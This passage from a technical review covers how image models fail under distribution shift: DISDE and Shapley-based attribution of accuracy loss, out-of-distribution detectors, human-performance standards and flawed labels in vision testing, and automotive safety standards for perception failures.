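| West Virginia to Maryland, education left out | 0.78 | 6.29 | 1.35 | Add education | 61% → 70% |
| Training only on people up to 25 | 0.23 | −0.01 | 17.21 | Collect data on all ages | 66% → 73% |
| Too many people up to 25 in training | 2.03 | 0.27 | 5.15 | Reweight the existing data | 69% → 80% |

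The method clearly separated changed inputs from a changed relation, but it distinguished less clearly between the two kinds of input change. In the last row, unfamiliar input is still the largest term, although the training data included every age. Someone looking only at the numbers might have collected new data when reweighting was enough. Cai and colleagues warn that the division between the two input terms can be somewhat arbitrary.

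### A repair that moved the error

The same team used DISDE to find out why a method designed for distribution shift had not helped a model classify land use in satellite images. The training images were from before 2013, and the new ones were from 2016 onward, with a different mix of regions.

Standard training minimises the average error on the training images. A *domain-adversarial neural network* (DANN) also uses unlabelled images from the new period. It learns internal features that are useful for the task but make it hard to tell which period an image came from. This is meant to give the part of the network that produces the answer similar inputs for old and new images.

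Cai and colleagues used each network's own features, taken from its next-to-last layer, in place of the raw images. These are the losses of accuracy in percentage points:

| Training method | Known hard cases | Changed relation | Unfamiliar input | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.82 | −0.04 | 4.62 | 7.40 |
| DANN | 0.25 | 5.29 | 1.49 | 7.03 |

DANN reduced the loss from changed inputs from 7.44 points to 1.74, as its designers intended. But the loss from a changed relation rose from about zero to 5.29 points, and DANN was no more accurate on the new images than standard training. The standard errors are at most 0.40 points, so these changes are unlikely to be due to chance.

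This could happen, for example, if DANN gives similar features to an old image and a new one that have different correct answers, so that the later part of the network can't distinguish them. In the driving example, a network that represented snow as if it were dusk would no longer detect anything unfamiliar, but it would still miss the pedestrians.

The two rows show that making the features look alike was not enough. A developer who had measured only the features' similarity would have thought the repair had worked. Because the rows describe different features, they are not evidence that the relation between the images themselves and land use changed more for DANN.

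### The split depends on the chosen features

The choice of features matters in every use of DISDE. In the Maryland example, the relation seemed to change because the data left out education, which affects employment and differs between the two states.

The driving example can show how large the effect is. Suppose the dusk pictures include dry roads, with an error of 25%, and wet roads, with an error of 50%. In training, 20% of the dusk pictures show wet roads, which gives the 30% average. In deployment 40% do, which gives 35%. The errors are the same as before, but the split depends on what the developer recorded:

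| Recorded features | Known hard cases | Changed relation | Unfamiliar input |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Day, dusk or snow | 22.5 | 5 | 12.5 |
| Day, dusk or snow, and wet or dry | 23.1 | 0 | 16.9 |

The changed relation disappears once the developer records wet roads, because it came from a change in the inputs that the coarser labels hid. With no features at all, the whole loss looks like a changed relation. A large changed-relation term is a reason to look for a missing feature before concluding that a learned pattern has stopped holding. But if the features are so detailed that every picture is unique, the two sets have no inputs in common and the method can't be used.

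DISDE also compares only two distributions at a time and works only with average errors, which can hide large changes in small groups. Singh and colleagues describe a hypothetical model with 85% accuracy at one hospital and 83% at another, where accuracy for one group of patients could still be much lower. Their method, SHIFT, first tests whether accuracy has fallen unacceptably in any sufficiently large group and then tests which variables could explain the drop. It keeps an explanation unless the data contradict it, so several explanations may remain when the dataset is small.

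### Sharing the loss among several causes

Developers often need a finer breakdown than "inputs" and "answers". In *Why did the Model Fail?*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023) split a change in performance among any number of causes. They treat each cause as a player in a cooperative game and calculate its share with the *Shapley value*, a rule for dividing a joint result among the players.

The share of the loss attributed to each cause can depend heavily on the order in which the changes are applied. Suppose dusk pictures go from 10% to 50% of the total and their error rises from 30% to 50%, while the rest are day pictures whose error stays at 5%. The overall error rises by 20 points, from 7.5% to 27.5%. If the mix changes first, it adds 10 points, and the higher error at dusk adds the other 10. If the error at dusk rises first, it adds only 2 points because dusk pictures are still rare,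 and the change of mix then adds 18.

The Shapley value is the average over all orders, which gives 14 points to the mix and 6 to the harder dusk pictures. For $n$ causes, the share of cause $d$ is

$$\text{Attr}(d) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{C \not\ni d} \binom{n-1}{|C|}^{-1} \big[V(C \cup \{d\}) - V(C)\big]$$

where $V(C)$ is the change in error when only the causes in the set $C$ have changed. The deployment data never show most of these combinations, so Zhang and colleagues estimate them by reweighting the training data with the help of classifiers, much as DISDE does.

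The method was tested on a model that predicts deaths in intensive care, trained in the Midwest and used in the South. Some older patients had been removed from the training data, and the method attributed 29.5% of the rise in error to age. Training on more data from older patients then improved performance in the South by 10.8%.

This level of detail requires the developer to know which variables cause which. Zhang and colleagues show why with two artificial worlds. In one, $X$ causes $Y$ and the distribution of $X$ shifts. In the other, $Y$ causes $X$ and the distribution of $Y$ shifts. A simple linear model's error changes by the same amount in both, but the change should be attributed to $X$ in the first and to $Y$ in the second. In general, the developer can't tell from observational data which of the two worlds is real.

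Zhang and colleagues applied the method to Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from five hospitals, and attributed most of the loss of accuracy between hospitals to changes in the images. They assumed that the image causes the label, because pathologists label the images by looking at them. One could also argue that the tumour causes the image, in which case the candidate causes would be differences between hospitals in how common tumours are and in how tumour and normal tissue look.

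The method also requires that everything in deployment could have occurred in training, so it can't handle the snow. Zhang and colleagues criticise DISDE for its "limited granularity". Cai and colleagues point out that the Shapley method doesn't handle inputs found in only one of the datasets.

### Recent uses in vision

*Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues, 2025) applied Shapley values to models that outline multiple sclerosis lesions in brain scans. The data came from 53 patients at four centres, and seven annotators outlined the lesions. The score measures how well two outlines overlap.

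When the team trained a model on one annotator's outlines and tested it against another's, differences in annotation accounted for an average loss of 7.4% and differences in the scans for 1.6%. When they tested the model on data from a new centre, the scans accounted for 6.5% and annotation for 2.6%. Both results are in the expected direction. The first also shows that a model can lose accuracy only because another expert draws the outline differently, which raises the question of whose outline is the ground truth.

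The averages are uncertain, since each is smaller than its standard deviation (5.8% to 9.1%). Gordaliza and colleagues also haven't yet tested the method on artificial data with known causes.

In a simulator, researchers can change one factor at a time, so they don't need to estimate missing combinations. Mallak and Maalouf (2026), in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, did this with networks that steer a simulated car from camera images. Moving from the countryside to the city reduced success by 31.15% on average, and moving from day to night by 31.00%. Replacing cars with animals reduced it by 10.27%, and adding rain by 6.86%.

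These losses are not additive. City and night together reduced accuracy by only 28.63%, less than either alone, perhaps because street lighting brings out useful edges. Changing from spring to summer and from day to night together reduced accuracy by 81.02%.

If we treat the city and night averages as a single case, their Shapley values are about 14% each. These values divide the joint loss fairly, but they are a poor guide to repair. Lighting the roads as brightly as day would gain nothing, despite night's 14% share, because the car would still be in the city, where the loss by day is 31.15%. When causes interact, a developer should test the repair itself instead of relying on each cause's share of the loss.

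### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A system can also use an *out-of-distribution (OOD) detector* to recognize unfamiliar input, then refuse to answer or hand over to a person. In the day, dusk and snow example, a perfect detector would reject every snow picture. The model would still be wrong on 35% of the remaining pictures, because dusk is not new to the model.

Most OOD detectors rely on a classifier that has learned only the familiar classes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) argues that this approach is mistaken in principle. Some of these detectors measure how far an input's internal features are from those of the training data, and others measure how unsure the classifier is about the label. Neither measures whether the input comes from a different distribution. A classifier that knows only cats and dogs may confidently call an aeroplane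 a dog if the aeroplane has the features that separate dogs from cats.

In one test, Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The network had never needed to tell cats from dogs, so their features overlapped. A standard distance-based detector scored an AUC of 0.537. (The AUC is the probability that the detector ranks a random unfamiliar image as stranger than a random familiar one, so guessing scores 0.5.)

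Detectors based on uncertainty also did badly. Across 14 image classifiers, with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, these detectors accepted over 60% of unfamiliar ones on average. They were also poor at separating unfamiliar images from ambiguous ones. ImageNet photographs that show several objects produced uncertain predictions, although such photographs are common in the training data. The AUC for separating these photographs from unfamiliar images was only about 0.6.

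These errors fell only slowly as models got larger. Training a network to make low-confidence predictions on a set of unusual images improved detection on most tests, but it cut accuracy by over 10% on altered versions of familiar things. This makes the method unsuitable if the model needs to work well in snow, not just detect it.

Generative models, which estimate how probable an input is under the training data, don't solve the problem either. Suppose training values follow a bell curve with mean 0 and new values follow one with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A value of −3 is very unusual in training, so a detector that flags improbable inputs would flag it, even though it is about 3,000 times more probable under the training distribution than under the new one. A good detector has to compare the two distributions, and developers rarely know the new one in advance.

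This criticism is convincing if the goal is to detect novelty, but novelty is not the same as error. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (Guan and Zhou, 2026) tested a tumour classifier on Camelyon17 images from two hospitals whose scanners differed from those at the reference hospitals. By one measure, the shift at the first hospital was about 130 times the normal variation, and the shift at the second was about 270 times. The classifier's AUC fell by about 0.25 at the first hospital and rose slightly at the second, despite the larger shift.

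The classifier's confidence was a better guide, because it dropped at the hospital where accuracy fell. So a measure of uncertainty can help predict errors even if it is poor at detecting novelty. However, two hospitals are a small test, and checking for low confidence misses errors that the model makes confidently, as with the aeroplane.

Some reported progress in OOD detection also comes from flawed tests. Developers often tune a detector on examples from one unfamiliar dataset and test it on other examples from the same dataset. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, held out whole datasets instead. On networks trained on CIFAR-100, a 100-class counterpart to CIFAR-10, an untuned detector had an AUC of 0.808. A detector fitted to the networks' features appeared to reach 0.945, but it scored only 0.747 on datasets left out of the fitting. It had learned to recognise particular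 datasets, so it had a prior-mismatch problem of its own. The common practice of choosing a single setting on a separate validation dataset did not inflate results in this way.

*From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) proposes using two scores, one for whether the input is familiar and one for whether the answer is likely to be right. The system answers only if both scores are high enough. This made classifiers more reliable when the new images were very different from the training data, but it helped little when they were similar.

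## Using human performance to decide which errors count

Every method so far assumes that the tester knows which answers are wrong. For ordinary software, a written specification settles this. A function that should reject negative numbers has a bug if it accepts one. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, point out that a learned model generally has no such specification, only a set of examples of what it should do. Testers still have to decide whether a wrong answer on a frosty or blurred picture is a defect, and they often use human performance as the standard.

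### If a person can see it

In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) turned this standard into a rule that a program can check. If a change to an image does not affect people's decisions, it should not affect the model's either.

To apply the rule, a tester has to measure how much a picture has changed. Filter settings are a poor measure, because brightening can ruin a bright photograph and improve a dark one. Hu and colleagues combine two existing measures of image quality. VSNR is infinite when people can't see the change. VIF estimates how much visual information survives, with 1 for a perfect copy and more than 1 for an improvement. The *visual change* is then

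$$\Delta_v = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if VSNR} = \infty \text{ or VIF} > 1 \\ 1 - \text{VIF} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The *human-tolerated range* runs from 0 to the largest visual change that leaves people's performance intact. Within this range, a model has to meet two requirements:

- **Correctness-preservation:** it must be at least as accurate on the altered images as on the originals.
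- **Prediction-preservation:** it must stick to its original answers as often as it does under the mildest changes. This requirement ignores whether the answers are right, so it needs no labels.

In one small example, the image classifier ResNet50 correctly classified one of three pictures and two of six versions with altered brightness. Its accuracy was one third in both cases, so it met the first requirement. It failed the second because it kept its original answer for only five of the six altered versions, although it did so for all three of the mildest.

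The rule compares a model with itself, so a model that is usually wrong can still pass the accuracy requirement. The rule also applies only to changes that keep the right answer the same, so it doesn't cover adding a third leg to a peacock.

### What people tolerated and what the models did

To find the ranges of visual change that people tolerate, Hu and colleagues recruited about 2,000 people online. Each picture appeared for 0.2 seconds, and participants then chose "car" or "not car". The team tested eight transformations of ImageNet photographs, with 1,000 pairs of original and altered pictures for each. Five people judged each picture, and nobody saw two versions of the same one. The researchers then sorted the pairs by visual change and looked for the point at which human performance fell by a statistically significant amount.

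| Transformation | Limit for accuracy | Limit for consistent answers |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Shifted colour channels | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 |

For frost, a model's accuracy should hold for visual changes up to 0.84, and its answers should stay consistent for changes up to 0.91. For brightness, the paper's text gives slightly different limits, 0.80 and 0.86. These limits don't apply to other kinds of image. On the small, blurry photographs of CIFAR-10, both limits for frost were 0.61, so a developer needs new human data for each kind of image.

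None of the 13 classifiers that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements with 95% confidence, and some clearly failed them. One CIFAR-10 model's accuracy fell from 99.4% to 91.3% under contrast changes that hadn't affected people's accuracy.

Other failures are much less convincing. Under Gaussian noise, ResNet50's accuracy fell only from 99.53% to 99.08%. To pass, a model's estimated loss in accuracy plus 1.645 times the standard deviation of that estimate had to be zero or less. The standard deviation was 0.61 points, so ResNet50 would have had to score about one point higher on noisy pictures than on clean ones. That was impossible, because its accuracy on clean pictures was already less than half a point below 100%.

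The method also assumes that people are unaffected unless the data show a significant drop, whereas it assumes that a model is affected unless the data show no drop. Reporting that no model passed therefore overstates the gap between people and models.

The comparisons between models are more useful. Under JPEG compression, one CIFAR-10 network ranked second of seven at preserving its accuracy but last at keeping its answers unchanged. Measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed that inconsistency.

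### Tests that change the right answer

Other tools, called *test input generators*, search for failures automatically. A generator typically starts with a picture that the model classifies correctly, alters it until the model's answer changes, and reports a failure. This assumes that the right answer hasn't changed. If the alterations turn a 5 into a 1 and the model answers "1", the generator reports a failure even though the model is right.

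A few such cases can make a test unreliable because the tool reports only the pictures on which the model's answer changed. Suppose the tool makes 10,000 altered pictures, of which 100 now show a different class, and the model classifies 99% of each group correctly. The model makes 99 real errors on the 9,900 pictures that kept their class. It also classifies 99 of the other 100 correctly, but the tool counts those answers as errors. About half of the reported failures are then false, although only 1% of the pictures changed class.

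Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, measured how often this happens. They call an input valid if a person can confidently give it a label from the task's list, so a picture of a car is not a valid input for an animal classifier. They ran five generators on handwritten 5s and on 5s from photographs of house numbers, and four of them on ImageNet pictures of pizza. They had 220 people assess the results, two to each picture.

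Riccio and Tonella also tried two automated checks, DAIV and SelfOracle. Both use a network that has learned to compress and rebuild the training images, and they reject a picture that the network rebuilds badly. The checks accepted 84% of the generated pictures and agreed with people 78% of the time. These averages hide large differences:

| Pictures and generator | Valid by DAIV / SelfOracle | Valid by people | Valid pictures that kept their label |
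|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, DLFuzz | 37% / 85% | 100% | 99% |
| Handwritten digits, DeepXplore | 35% / 35% | 81% | 92% |
| Handwritten digits, Sinvad | 97% / 100% | 100% | 58% |
| House numbers, Sinvad | 100% / 100% | 90% | 9% |
| House numbers, DeepJanus | 0% / 1% | 61% | 9% |
| ImageNet, Sinvad | 100% / 100% | 60% | 83% |

(The human figures leave out pictures on which the two assessors disagreed.)

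Sinvad's house numbers show most clearly why someone has to check a generated picture's label as well as its validity. Nearly all of them looked like house numbers, but most no longer looked like a 5. The assessors confirmed only about six of the 100 "errors" that the tool reported. Across all five generators, only 38% of the valid house numbers kept their label.

The automated checks go wrong because they measure how familiar a picture is, not whether people can read it. People could read many of the plain black-and-white house numbers that DeepJanus drew, although the drawings looked nothing like the training photographs. Conversely, the checks accepted some of Sinvad's ImageNet pictures that were patchworks of familiar textures, but people saw no real object in them.

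This also casts doubt on the earlier report by Dola and colleagues that, on average, 42% of the tests from three generators were invalid. They used the method that Riccio and Tonella later tested as DAIV, which rejected most of DLFuzz's handwritten digits, although the human assessors accepted every digit on which they agreed. The true share of invalid tests may well be lower. Still, invalid tests can make testing look more thorough than it is. Developers often judge thoroughness by the share of the network's units that the tests activate, and in one of Dola and colleagues' examples, adding invalid tests raised this share from 69% to 81%.

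### Labels that people got wrong

People also choose the labels for ordinary photographs, and here too a correct answer can count as an error. ImageNet's creators asked annotators only whether one proposed label fitted the picture. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) reports that they told annotators to ignore any other objects, so a label could pass this check without describing the main object.

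*When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) describes an expert review of every mistake that leading classifiers still made on ImageNet. According to the summary in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024), 298 of 676 supposed mistakes (44%) were correct or ambiguous, or had a faulty label. Like the mislabelled photographs that Guo found, these bad items are concentrated among the pictures that models get wrong.

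It helps to let reviewers say that an item has no clear answer. In *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), people sorted supposed mistakes into clear mistakes, answers that were not mistakes, and cases they could not decide. If a tester allows only "right" and "wrong", the undecidable cases have to go into one of those groups and will make it misleading.

Better labels can change the comparison between models. Volkov and colleagues, who relabelled the whole ImageNet validation set, found that GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 72.5% to 77.6% under the new labels, while that of EVA-02, a specialised classifier, rose by only 0.05 points from 91.3%. The split by type of picture is more revealing. These are the results for pictures with a single valid label:

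| Model | Old label confirmed | Old label rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 80.9% | 46.1% |
| EVA-02 | 96.9% | 35.6% |

EVA-02 is far better where the old label was right and worse where the old label was wrong. This is probably because it learned from ImageNet's training labels, which came from a similar process, and picked up the annotators' habits along with the classes. If so, the old test rewarded it for a prior about how ImageNet pictures are labeled. The labels from Volkov and colleagues may be biased in the other direction, because their annotators saw suggestions from other models, which Volkov and colleagues acknowledge may have influenced them.

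The same team estimated that errors are even more common in test sets derived from ImageNet, with at least 2,861 wrong labels among the 50,889 pictures in ImageNet-Sketch. They looked at pictures on which two quite different models agreed with each other but not with the label. This method assumes that the models are as reliable on sketches as on photographs, which is doubtful because every model the team tested did worse on drawings, toys and other stylised objects. Some of the "wrong labels" could therefore be mistakes that both models made.

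There may be no definitive set of correct labels. Earlier relabelling projects reported that 11% to 22% of ImageNet photographs have more than one valid label, compared with 33% for Volkov and colleagues. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) reports that one of these projects left about 6% of the images unlabelled because they were ambiguous. Much of the variation comes from the instructions given to annotators. Volkov and colleagues first asked annotators to label every visible object, then dropped that rule because the labels came to depend on how hard each annotator looked.

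### Performance and competence

Even with a valid picture and a correct label, a model can fail for reasons that have little to do with what it can perceive. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that psychologists' distinction between competence (what someone can do) and performance (what they do on one occasion) should apply to machines too. Babies, for example, stare longer at a puppet show when an object floats without support, as if surprised. They seem to drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands, rather than because they don't know that things fall.

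Removing an obstacle can also provide evidence that an ability is missing. A chimpanzee raised among people doesn't learn to speak, but that may be because it has the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore tried to teach sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. Nim learned some signs and short phrases but never the grammar, which makes it more likely that chimpanzees lack the ability to learn language.

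Firestone suggests three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fairer:

- **Limit the machine like a person.** When researchers made an attack work on networks that received images through a simulated retina, the altered cat took on dog-like features that people could see too.
- **Limit the person like a machine**, for example by making people choose from the machine's list of labels, as Zhou and Firestone did with adversarial images.
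- **Give each the version of the task that suits it**, even if they then see different pictures.

The third suggestion changed the conclusion of a well-known experiment. Ullman and colleagues had cropped and blurred photographs until most people could no longer recognise the object. The share of people who recognised the object fell by 0.71 on average between the smallest recognisable crop and the next one down. The drop for computer vision models on the same crops was only 0.14, so the researchers concluded that human vision uses features and processes that the models lack.

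But those crops were the ones at which people began to fail. In *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020) repeated the search with a neural network choosing the crops. At the crops where the network itself began to fail, its confidence in the right answer fell by 0.99 on average. So the network is also very sensitive to small details, but to different ones from people. The sizes of the two drops still can't be compared directly, because one is a share of people and the other is a single network's confidence.

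This is one of five checks that Funke and colleagues recommend:

1. Isolate the property under study from other differences between the systems.
2. Match the test conditions.
3. Don't assume that a mechanism is necessary because it is sufficient.
4. Test whether the result holds beyond the original setting.
5. Don't read human strategies into a machine's behaviour.

The third check applies to the Rotating Snakes illusion. Funke and colleagues argue that PredNet, the video-predicting network, can't produce it the way people do, because people need small eye movements or blinks to see the illusion and the network has neither.

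Funke and colleagues also tested Firestone's own example of a genuine difference between people and machines. Nine networks had failed to learn to tell whether two shapes are the same, one of them after a million examples. Firestone looked for superficial explanations, found none, and concluded that the difference was deep. Funke and colleagues then used a larger network, already trained on ImageNet, and it learned the tasks from 28,000 examples. A failure that has survived every check so far may therefore still disappear in a later experiment. With only 1,000 examples, the network still did worse on these tasks than on tasks about spatial relations. But people have a lifetime of visual experience, so this comparison may not be fair either.

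### Success without competence

A model can also pass a test without the ability that the test is meant to measure. Funke and colleagues trained a network to tell whether a picture contains a closed outline among scattered lines. It was right 99.95% of the time, compared with 88% for people. People are thought to do this task by following the line and joining its parts into a whole, but the network's accuracy does not show that it did the same.

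On new versions of the pictures, the network could still handle curved outlines and extra corners. Its accuracy fell almost to chance when the lines had a different width or, in some cases, a different colour. People scored 91% when the lines were white instead of black.

A second network, limited to patches 33 pixels across, still reached nearly 90%. It used a shortcut in the training pictures, where a short line with a loose end usually belonged to an open outline because the scattered lines were all longer. The original network probably used something else, since it passed a test on which this shortcut fails. Nobody knows exactly what the original network learned, but it evidently didn't learn a general idea of a closed outline.

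A comparison with human performance could not have exposed this, because the network outperformed humans. The tester had to change something that shouldn't affect the answers and see whether they changed. Hu and colleagues' rule works the same way.

However, a strategy can differ from ours and still be a real ability. In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) compare a program that looks up memorised sums with one that has learned a general method of addition different from ours. Only the first lacks competence, because it can't handle new sums. They also argue that researchers readily question whether a model's successes show real ability, but tend to accept its failures as evidence that it lacks the ability. In one comparison, people had received instructions and practice on difficult grammar, while the models got neither. Once the prompt included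 a few examples, the models did as well as people or better.

### Which people, and under what conditions

The human standard depends on how researchers test people. Lepori and Firestone (2020), in *Can you hear me now?*, studied distorted voice commands that speech software understands. In earlier work, no listener had been able to write these commands down, and the researchers had called them unintelligible. When asked easier questions, people could tell the commands from the same recordings played backwards, complete familiar phrases and solve spoken sums. People could therefore recognize part of what the software recognized, which the earlier test had not shown.

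The limits for frost and blur also depend on how people were tested. Hu and colleagues gave people 0.2 seconds per picture, and with more time they might have tolerated more frost or blur. With a harder question than "car or not car", such as which way the car is facing, they might have tolerated less. The limits may therefore not hold for a task with a different viewing time or question.

In recent tests of vision-language models, Hou and colleagues used human performance to set a target score, Mayer and colleagues used it to show that scans were readable, and Shinozaki and colleagues used it to find an invalid test. Mayer and colleagues tested three medical students, which is enough to show that someone can read a scan but too few to set a target. To set one, *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* recommends testing enough people who are new to the task and giving people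 and machines the same test items.

People scored below 100% in all three of these studies. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, Buckner warns against "anthropofabulation", or judging machines against an inflated idea of what people can do. Testers can avoid this by measuring human performance and reporting the typical score rather than the best participant's.

### Where the human standard gives the wrong verdict

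If people can read a picture and a model can't, the test is probably valid and the picture contains the information needed to read it. The error could then come from a fault in the model or from a prior that people don't share, and human performance alone can't show which. If people make the same mistake, the picture may be unreadable, or people and the model may have similar priors.

People's priors can also make the standard too lenient. Human drivers may misjudge their speed in fog, so the standard would not require a camera system to judge speed correctly there, although a system that did would be safer. Hu and colleagues present human performance as a minimum, but that minimum is too low for some tasks.

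Human labels have a similar weakness. In a study by Volkov and colleagues, trained annotators reconsidered their labels for difficult ImageNet pictures where GPT-4o had disagreed with them. In about half of these cases, they accepted the model's answer or added it to their own. A tester using their original labels would have marked all those answers wrong.

The standard can also be too strict for a model that uses information people can't see. The cat and dog classifier from the section on adversarial inputs was right 98.7% of the time with a coarse and a fine measurement, and 84.1% with the coarse one alone. Suppose a person uses only the coarse measurement, and JPEG compression removes the fine one. The person's accuracy stays at 84.1%, and the classifier's drops to the same level if it recognises the loss and uses only the coarse measurement. The classifier is never less accurate than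 the person, but it fails the correctness requirement by almost 15 points. Comparing the two accuracies directly, as well as the change in each, would prevent this mistake.

For some sensors, such as lidar, testers have no human performance to compare with. They could show people a plot of the readings, but the answers would depend partly on how the plot was drawn. The visual-change measure doesn't help either, because it estimates how good a picture looks to people. To judge a lidar system's errors, testers need an independent record of the scene, such as the measured distance to a wall or the known position of a pedestrian.

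## Camera, radar and lidar failures in vehicles on the road

When a car fails to brake for a pedestrian, its camera may be broken, or every part may be working as its engineers intended. Vehicle safety standards treat these two cases separately.

### Malfunctions and functional insufficiencies

ISO 26262 (current edition 2018) covers malfunctions, which it defines as a system's failures or unintended behaviour "with respect to its design intent" (Koopman and Widen, 2024, *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*). The cause may be random, such as a chip that burns out, or systematic, such as a software bug that every car shares. Engineers rate each hazardous event by how badly it could hurt people, how often the situation arises and how well someone could control it. These ratings determine how strict the safety measures must be. The standard also requires evidence about individual software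 components, such as tests of each unit (*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, 2026).

Koopman and Widen point out that this approach assumes a car is safe if it does exactly what its designers intended. That assumption is doubtful for a car that relies on sensors, because a sensor can give wrong or missing data without being broken. *Scenario-Based Safety Assessment Framework for Automated Vehicles* (Ploeg, de Gelder and colleagues, 2021) gives the examples of radar "ghosts", which are detections of objects that aren't there, and cameras blinded by direct sunlight.

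ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), usually called ISO 21448, covers these cases. It calls the cause a *functional insufficiency*, meaning a gap in a system's specification or performance that causes hazards though nothing has malfunctioned. There are two types:

- An **insufficiency of specification** is a gap or mistake in the requirements. For example, engineers may have asked for a detection range that is too short for the roads on which the car will drive.
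- A **performance insufficiency** is a limit of the technology, such as a detector that misses too many obstacles.

A *triggering condition* is a set of circumstances, such as fog or an unusually shaped vehicle, in which an insufficiency leads to hazardous behaviour. Until those circumstances arise, the insufficiency does no harm and may go unnoticed.

The difference between what ISO 21448 and ISO 26262 cover can be small. Noise from a sensor mounted where it vibrates falls under ISO 21448, but a broken sensor falls under ISO 26262. ISO acknowledges that functional insufficiencies could be called systematic faults, but treats them separately because they need different remedies.

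ISO's division is also different from the one between faults and prior-mismatch errors:

| Cause of the error | Vehicle standard | Fault or prior mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| A radar unit has slipped out of alignment | ISO 26262 | Fault |
| A bug makes the software depart from its specification | ISO 26262 | Fault |
| A detector can't pick out people in fog | ISO 21448, performance | Fault (missing ability) |
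| A detector has learned that pedestrians stand upright and misses one who is crouching | ISO 21448, performance | Prior mismatch |
| The specification assumes that traffic follows its lane | ISO 21448, specification | Prior mismatch |
| The specification allows a speed at which the car can't stop in time | ISO 21448, specification | Fault |

An engineer who has ruled out a malfunction therefore still has to find out whether a prior caused the error. Ruling out malfunctions also does little to show that a system is safe, a point that *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) makes about poor perception. The paper presents a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, for the learned part of a pedestrian emergency braking system. The system ran only in a simulator and under very limited conditions, but the safety case still needed 34 documents and other pieces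 of evidence.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds for AI

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, adapts both standards to AI and keeps the division between them. It adds a model of how errors in AI systems arise, a method for setting safety requirements for an AI component, and guidance on reassessing the system once it is on the road. It also requires engineers to specify, check and maintain the dataset. An engineer who checks the data for missing kinds of pedestrian can find a likely prior mismatch before training starts.

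The document sets no general limits on error rates because AI has too many different uses in cars. Instead, it guides developers in building a safety argument for their own project. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that this approach assumes someone has already turned the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into target error rates for the AI component. It argues that nobody has done so for cars that drive themselves in some conditions and hand control back to a driver in others.

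*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) describes ISO/PAS 8800 as the most comprehensive guidance on the risks of machine learning, but concludes that current standards don't fully cover the weaknesses of deep neural networks. ISO lists both ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 as due for revision.

### From a missed frame to a crash

It is hard to set a target error rate because the same number of errors can be harmless or dangerous, depending on when they occur. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, therefore add time to ISO 21448's account of cause and effect. Their chain runs as follows:

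1. The scene contains a triggering condition, such as an oddly shaped van standing in fog.
2. This condition activates an insufficiency in one component, such as the object detector.
3. The detector produces a sequence of errors. For example, it misses the van in frame after frame.
4. The errors pass through the rest of the software and cause hazardous behaviour, such as a car that stops braking.
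5. If the van is blocking the lane, the car hits it unless someone intervenes.

The van's colour affects the camera image but not whether a failure to brake causes a crash, which depends partly on the road's grip. Grip doesn't affect the image, so a test that varies only the camera image can measure how often errors happen, but not how dangerous they are.

In Czarnecki and Kuwajima's worked example, a car travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) approaches a stationary vehicle 117.5 metres ahead and plans to stop 5 metres behind it. Braking gently at 1 m/s² takes 15 seconds, or 150 frames at ten frames a second. Whenever the car fails to detect the vehicle, it speeds up by 1 m/s², to a maximum of 15 m/s. When it detects the vehicle again, at distance $d$ and speed $v$, it needs to brake at

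$$a = \frac{v^2}{2(d - 5)}$$

and can brake at up to 8 m/s².

If the detector misses one frame at the start, the car travels 1.5 metres without braking. The braking it needs rises from 1.00 to about 1.01 m/s², which no passenger would notice. A run of 20 missed frames, lasting two seconds, has very different effects at different points in the approach:

| Speed when the run starts | Distance to the vehicle | Speed after the run | Distance left | Shortest stopping distance | Result |
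|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s | 117.5 m | 15 m/s | 87.5 m | 14.1 m | Stops easily |
| 5 m/s | 17.5 m | 7 m/s | 5.5 m | 3.1 m | Stops 2.4 m away |
| 2.5 m/s | 8.1 m | 4.5 m/s | 1.1 m | 1.3 m | Hits it at 1.5 m/s |

The shortest gap in braking that can cause a collision is 1.97 seconds, so Czarnecki and Kuwajima conclude that missing fewer than 19 of the 150 frames can't cause a crash. An impact above 10.3 m/s, their most severe injury class, requires gaps totaling more than 3.57 seconds. If the detector never finds the vehicle, the car hits it at the full 15 m/s.

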